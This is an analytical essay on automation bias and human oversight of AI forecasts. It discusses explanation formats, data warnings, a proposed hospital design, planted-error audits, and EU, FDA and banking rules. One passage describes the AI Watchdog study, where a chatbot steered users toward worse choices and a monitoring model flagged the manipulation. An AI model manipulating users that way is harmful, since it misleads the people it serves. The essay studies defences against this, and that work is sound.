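Two of the paper's conclusions do not match its figures. It states that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but the answer alone had the highest rate of false trust. Traces and one-sided arguments made people more willing to accept answers, especially right ones. The paper also describes two-sided arguments as the only material that helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but in its table summaries did both as well, by smaller amounts.

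The groups were also too small to settle much. Each made about 200 judgements, so the margin of error for the 6.6-point difference is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.604 × 0.396 / 200 + 0.538 × 0.462 / 200) ≈ 0.097

The true effect of two-sided arguments could therefore be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 16. This range may be too narrow, because the calculation assumes that each person's eight judgements were independent. A study would need around 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Palod and colleagues' results are a good reason to run that larger study before any hospital uses them to rewrite its explanations.

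Two-sided arguments may also lead people to reject good advice. When participants said they already knew how to solve a problem, they judged correctly 80.0% of the time if they saw only the answer and 61.5% of the time if they saw both sides. Few judgements fell into this category, so chance could explain the difference. Still, experts might well reject a right answer after reading a persuasive case against it.

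People's opinions of the material were again a poor guide to how accurately they judged the answers. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful 83% of the time and the reasoning trace only 56.5% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and 56% of their judgements were correct, compared with 67% of their judgements when they found it unhelpful.

A language model asked to argue against the hospital's forecast of 80 might write that admissions often recover after a quiet week. It might also raise the possibility of a failed data feed, since language models tend to mention problems more often when asked for them. But a model that has only the daily totals could make the same argument about any quiet week. A manager who had read about possible feed failures on a hundred normal mornings would probably ignore the next warning.

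### Ranges and probabilities

A forecast of 80 admissions could come with a range, such as 64 to 96, or with the probability that admissions will exceed the hospital's capacity. Both are quick to read and can help people plan, but it is less clear whether they reduce over-reliance.

In one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, people saw an explanation and, whenever the AI was unsure, its percentage confidence. They did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which confidence scores made people's trust better match the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If an AI gives 70% confidence to each of ten answers, people may correctly expect three to be wrong without knowing which ones.

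*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review that pooled studies of clinicians working with language models, recommends interfaces that show uncertainty and help people check the output. The review describes the evidence as preliminary. Only three studies measured time. In those, working with a language model took 0.4 minutes longer on average, but the plausible range ran from about 4 minutes saved to 5 minutes lost.

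A range covers only the kinds of error that its designer allowed for. Suppose the hospital's actual admissions normally differ from the forecast with a standard deviation of 8. The usual 95% range around the faulty forecast would be:

80 ± 1.96 × 8 ≈ 64 to 96

The true figure of 100 lies outside this range. A manager who sees the range has more reason to rule out 100 than one who sees only a forecast of 80, because the range appears to account for uncertainty. A range widened every day to allow for a missing ward would reach 116 and be of little use for deciding how many nurses to call in.

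If the system detects that one ward has sent no data, it can give two forecasts, 80 if the ward has closed and 100 if its feed has failed. This is better than a single wide range because it shows readers that the forecast depends on whether the ward has closed, which they can check with a phone call.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that when language models make the forecast themselves, their uncertainty is harder to calculate reliably than that of earlier forecasting models. They also describe systems that explain alternative forecasts when the AI's confidence is low and only the leading forecast when it is high. If a data flaw left the confidence high, such a system would explain only the leading forecast when the reader most needed to see alternatives.

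### Warnings about the data

The measures so far mostly try to make people more careful with the advice they have, whereas a data warning gives them new information. An ordinary program can run checks like the ward count and show any mismatch on the screen before the reader reaches the written explanation.

If the warning is separate from the explanation, the language model can't leave it out or explain it away. Showing the warning first also helps, because a manager who has just read about a decline after the holidays already has a reason for the low number. The explanation can still mention the fault, but the reader no longer depends on it to do so.

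*AI Watchdog* tested warnings about manipulation rather than bad data. 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards particular choices, such as a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. A second language model monitored the conversation and, in some groups, showed a warning when it detected manipulation. People could dismiss the warning or had to write a reply to it.

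Without intervention, people followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. With warnings they could dismiss, they followed 53.7%, and the share who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%. When they had to write a reply, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either rate. Teaching people about manipulation beforehand lowered the rate from 71.7% to about 60%, but the drop was not quite statistically significant. With 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that requiring a reply weakened the warning, but there was no sign that it helped.

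The experiment measured only how often people followed manipulative recommendations, so we can't tell from it whether the warnings also made people reject good ones. The warnings didn't make people better at pointing out which messages were manipulative, and 80% of all participants never flagged one. Vague suspicion may be enough to avoid a bad hotel, but correcting a forecast requires knowing what is wrong with it. A manager who distrusts the figure of 80 without knowing why could just as easily plan for 70, so her warning should name the missing ward.

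The wording may also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI, but when a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI instead flagged a feature of the case without recommending an action, their decisions remained unbiased. "Ward C has sent no data since yesterday" is such a flag, whereas "increase staffing by 25%" is a recommendation that could be wrong if the ward has closed.

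#### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a ward's feed fails on 1% of mornings. The program catches 95% of the failures but also gives a warning on 2% of normal mornings, perhaps because a report is late. The chance that a warning is real is then:

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 32%

About two in three warnings would be false. If it takes three minutes to phone a ward, the manager would spend about nine minutes on calls for every fault she found. If she had no warnings and phoned all five wards every morning, she would spend 25 hours for every fault.

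The calculation assumes she keeps making the calls. If a hospital added similar warnings for hundreds of inputs, staff might start dismissing them all. *AI Watchdog* also gives a reason to keep measuring a warning system after people start using it. Its monitoring model agreed with the researchers' script 92% of the time when they selected it, but only about 80% during the experiment.

A data warning can catch only faults that someone thought to check for. Counting the wards that report will not reveal that one of them reports only half its patients, and a range check will not catch a normal pulse reading that belongs to someone else. Cognitive forcing and independent estimates could help with these faults, provided the reader has some outside knowledge.

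### A proposed design for the failed ward feed

The hospital could combine several of these measures. The following design is a proposal, not a tested remedy.

1. The manager records how many admissions she expects, using what she knows from the wards. The system keeps this number out of the language model's prompt.
2. The screen shows how many wards have reported and names any that have not. If one is missing, the manager phones it before continuing.
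3. The screen shows the forecast and its range next to her estimate. If the missing ward doesn't answer, it shows one forecast for a closed ward and another for a failed feed.
4. Only then does the written explanation appear. The language model receives the ward count and must begin with any ward that is missing.

On the first morning of the failure, the forecast falls only from 100 to 97. If the manager has recorded her own estimate of 100, the difference is too small to worry her, so recording it doesn't help. But the screen also shows that only four of the five wards have reported. She phones the fifth, learns that it admitted 20 patients, and enters the number. The forecast returns to 100, and there is no longer a decline for the AI to explain.

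If she skips the call every day for a week, the forecast reaches 80. Her own estimate may then help, as long as she has not begun to base it on the faulty totals. Seeing her estimate of 100 beside the forecast of 80 gives her another reason to phone the ward.

The program has to take the ward count from a log of the messages the database has received. If it counted wards in the admissions table instead, it would find a figure for all five, because the database stores missing figures as zeros.

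On most mornings, the extra steps might take half a minute, or about three hours a year. At the failure and false alarm rates assumed above, the manager would also make about 11 calls a year, taking roughly another half hour. Her own estimate could be a bigger problem than the lost time. Once she has written down 100, she may be reluctant to accept a sound forecast of 85, even though the forecast is probably more accurate than her estimate on a normal day.

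To test the design, researchers could randomly assign managers to receive the ordinary forecast and explanation, the same screen with a ward count, or all four steps. They would simulate a failed feed on some mornings, a ward closure on others, and an ordinary day on the rest. They would record who phoned the ward and compare each manager's staffing plan with the number of patients who needed care.

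The mornings with a closed ward are essential because, without them, a design that led managers to override every low forecast would look like a success. The normal mornings would show how much good advice the managers rejected. If the ward count alone led to equally good plans, the hospital should keep it and drop the other steps. That would not be surprising, since the simplest warning in *AI Watchdog* worked at least as well as the one that required a reply.

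## Organisational checks, law and liability

In the proposed design for the failed ward feed, a program counts the wards before the manager sees a forecast. The hospital could also have the program withhold the forecast until someone phones the missing ward. Catching a data flaw at this stage protects every reader of the forecast. A program can also compare thousands of records, while a doctor sees one patient at a time.

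Suppose a laboratory changes the units of a test, which makes the risk scores of 200 patients wrong. If each patient's doctor has a 40% chance of overruling a wrong score, an average of 120 patients will be treated based on one. A program that compares this week's average result with last week's could stop all 200 scores with one alarm. If the program had a 70% chance of detecting the change, the average number of patients treated based on a wrong score would fall from 120 to 36.

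Choosing sceptical staff is unlikely to work as well. Vinas and colleagues found that wrong AI labels influenced most physicians, whatever their attitude to AI. Readers are still useful for finding faults that affect a single record, such as a plausible reading that belongs to another patient.

### Checks an organisation can run

Automated input checks are usually the cheapest. A simple range check would have caught every corrupted forecast in the electricity experiment, but many real faults are less extreme. Checking a shared data feed once makes more sense than checking it separately for each model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to consider how reliance on the same data could affect several models at once.

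The case for validation by people who did not build the model rests mostly on flaws that outsiders have found. Researchers in Michigan found that Epic's first sepsis model performed much worse than Epic had reported, and Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four papers on civil war that had passed peer review. These are strong examples, but we can't tell from them how many flaws outside reviewers miss.

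A baseline is a forecast made by a very simple method, such as repeating last year's figure for the same week. It can show that a complicated model adds nothing, as logistic regression did for three of the civil war papers, or reveal a fault while the model is in daily use. Suppose the hospital averaged 100 admissions a day in the same week last year and investigates whenever the forecast differs from that by more than 10. After the ward's feed fails, the forecast drops by about 2.9 a day, so the difference passes 10 on the fourth day.

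The ward count catches this fault three days earlier than the baseline does, but the baseline would also catch a fault that leaves the count at five, such as every ward losing a fifth of its records. The baseline works because last year's figure predates the fault. A baseline calculated from the past seven days would fall along with the forecast.

An organisation can plant wrong forecasts to find out how often reviewers catch them. Airports do something similar, using software to insert pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. A hospital could use invented patients, so that nobody's treatment depends on the answer. The test should also include correct forecasts, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It would then measure h, the share of errors that reviewers fix, and f, the share of correct forecasts that they wrongly change.

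A small audit gives only a rough answer. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimate of h is 40%, with a margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.21

The true rate could be from about 19% to 61%. With 200 planted errors, the margin shrinks to 7 percentage points. Reviewers may also be more alert during an audit than on an ordinary day, which would make the result too favourable. Experiments with planted errors show that this method can measure over-reliance, but not whether regular audits would reduce it. For forecasts with written explanations, regular audits are therefore a recommendation rather than a proven remedy.

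Recording overrides and outcomes is also mainly a recommendation. In a September 2026 opinion article on professional ethics, which Sánchez cites, Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a system's advice, and to give a reason other than that the system produced it. The San Diego hospitals already collected a simpler record when clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to sepsis alerts. If doctors on one ward suddenly reject twice as many scores as usual, an analyst should check that ward's data. Outcomes need more careful interpretation. A patient's recovery after an alert doesn't show that the alert was false, because the patient may have recovered thanks to treatment the alert prompted.

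Someone also needs the authority to stop using a model. Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly in Michigan results published in 2021, yet more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. Some may have had good results of their own, but publishing a flaw isn't enough to end a model's use. Stopping a useful system can also do harm. In Skitka's flight simulator, students who flew without an aid made more mistakes overall than those who had one. A hospital could limit that harm by withholding only the affected forecasts and agreeing in advance what staff will use instead.

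### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Developers must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency EU law calls automation bias.

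These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include assessing whether people are creditworthy, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready.

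Older systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a lender starts using a credit model in November 2027, the rules will apply only if the model's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The same regulation also relaxed a separate training duty, so organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and must only take measures to support that understanding.

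Awareness of automation bias alone protects people only weakly, since the students who took Skitka's short lesson and the physicians who took the course in Pakistan still made errors due to the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also describes how hard it is to enforce a duty to raise awareness.

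For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member made no significant difference, but the two students flew together. Separate checks might work better because neither person can rely on the other. But two people who look at the same faulty record can easily make the same mistake.

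### American guidance on clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. American law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires the software to be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the recommendations.

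*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued by the FDA on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, and states that the bias increases when people must act urgently. The FDA therefore does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the fourth criterion, since clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. This reasoning is close to the argument's fourth premise.

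The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. If the same software predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device. A sepsis warning four hours ahead would presumably be regulated too. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has left unclear when a decision counts as time-critical, and criticises the agency's silence on AI.

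The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and what inputs it needs. It also recommends that the software alert the clinician to missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. This is the most useful recommendation in the guidance for data flaws, because a doctor who sees that today's kidney test is missing can order another one. A description of the algorithm is the same every day, so it would not reveal the missing test.

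The exemption gives developers a commercial reason to explain their software's advice, because they may avoid device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for it. A fluent explanation that didn't mention that a test result was missing would not follow the FDA's recommendations. But the FDA asks whether the software enables clinicians to review the advice, and a developer could satisfy that without showing that they do. The FDA adds only that some developers may need to test their software with users.

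### American guidance for banks

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by experts, from its development to its daily use. The experts must have enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to do so objectively, and enough influence to get it changed. An analyst who notices a broken data feed but can't persuade anyone to hold back the forecast does not meet this standard.

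The supervisors recommend validating a model before its first use. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, it can limit how staff use it or monitor it more closely. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code or data secret. Many hospitals did not validate the sepsis prediction tools they bought. After a bank starts using a model, it should compare the forecasts with what happened and check whether the data are still relevant.

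However, the Federal Reserve and the other supervisors excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because these technologies are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers a statistical model that forecasts loan defaults, but not the language model that explains its forecasts. The supervisors leave each bank to decide how to control such tools. In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported that the supervisors planned to ask for information about generative AI and agents.

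The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The table compares what the three texts require or recommend.

| Text | Explanations | Checks on data | Proof that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | People must be able to interpret the output | People must be able to detect anomalies; other articles cover the data themselves | No specific test |
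| FDA guidance | Plain-language basis for the advice | Data quality requirements, and notice of missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | Testing with users in some cases |
| Federal Reserve guidance | Interpretability measures as one option for validation | Assessment of data quality and relevance | Comparison of forecasts with outcomes, which tests the model rather than its reviewers |

A hospital or bank could therefore follow all three without ever measuring how often its staff catch a wrong forecast.

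### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green (2022) argues that this omission is dangerous. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the evidence that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt, and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms do. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review has nevertheless become the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

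Some invented figures show how oversight could leave people worse off. Suppose an agency's staff make the wrong decision 7% of the time and an algorithm is wrong 10% of the time. The agency would normally reject the algorithm, but it adopts it because a person will review every decision. If the reviewers fix 40% of the errors and spoil 2% of the correct decisions, the error rate is:

0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 7.8%

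The agency now makes more mistakes than its staff made alone, and it can truthfully tell the public that a person checks every case. But if the staff working alone had been wrong 15% of the time, the same arrangement would have nearly halved errors.

A defender of required oversight can reply that it is not meant to be the only safeguard. Under Article 14, it applies particularly to risks that remain after a system has met the act's other requirements. If an agency is going to use the algorithm anyway, imperfect review may be better than none, since it lowers the error rate in the example from 10% to 7.8%. A person with the power to override can also respond to circumstances the designers did not foresee.

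This reply is convincing where the other safeguards exist and work, but not where an organisation cites its reviewers as a safeguard instead of checking its data. Green also does not want to leave people out. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval of both. A planted-error audit could supply some of the evidence about oversight, and defenders of oversight would have little reason to object to one.

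### Malpractice and the incentive to defer

Even a reviewer who notices a problem may have a legal reason to keep quiet about it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) drew attention to experiments with mock juries. The main study appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in a patient's chest.

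The researchers varied what people were told about AI. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the AI's disagreement must have made people judge the mistake more harshly. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had detected the cancer.

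People were more lenient towards the doctor when they were told about the AI's mistakes. When the doctor and the AI had both missed the bleeding, and people learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. A hospital that measures its AI's error rate could therefore help its doctors in court as well as in their clinical work.

In these cases, the AI was right. If a doctor overrides a score that is wrong because of a data flaw, she may prevent the harm, leaving no reason for a lawsuit. Overrides are therefore more likely to reach court when the AI was right. That gives a cautious doctor a reason to defer to the AI, unless following bad advice would expose her to just as much blame.

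Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted an AI about the chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. The researchers analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

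The table gives the Americans' average ratings, arranged by the treatment the patient received.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Whether a doctor chose the standard or a nonstandard dose, the AI's agreement raised her rating by 0.42 points. When the AI recommended standard care, a doctor who rejected the advice lost both the AI's support and the protection of normal practice, and her rating fell by 0.71 points. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings, because a doctor who accepted it had the AI's support and one who rejected it was following normal practice.

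The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. The physicians also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03), so the incentive to follow conventional AI advice does not seem to depend on having a jury. But differences of less than a point on a seven-point scale may not change many verdicts, and the participants read short descriptions instead of hearing a trial.

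A doctor may be able to protect herself from liability by forming her own view before seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 people, again about missed bleeding in the brain that an AI had found. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, so the benefit could be modest or very large. The experiment measured blame, not accuracy. In the trials described earlier, accuracy did not clearly improve when doctors answered first.

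None of these experiments measured whether fear of a lawsuit makes doctors defer to AI. Bettelheim reports that the lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, is concerned that this fear might instead lead them to order more scans. There are also few real cases to learn from. According to Sánchez, Sokol reports that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. In principle, a doctor could be liable for following wrong advice or for ignoring correct advice.

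According to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), the American Medical Association called in November for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Such a law could strengthen the incentive to defer to the AI, depending on its wording. If "as intended" came to mean following the AI's advice, a doctor who overrode a suspicious score would lose the protection.

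The association also wants hospitals and other organisations to be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular AI product. A doctor can't inspect the data feeds behind a risk score, but her hospital can, and it would have more reason to do so if it had to pay for harm caused by a ward's data being missing.
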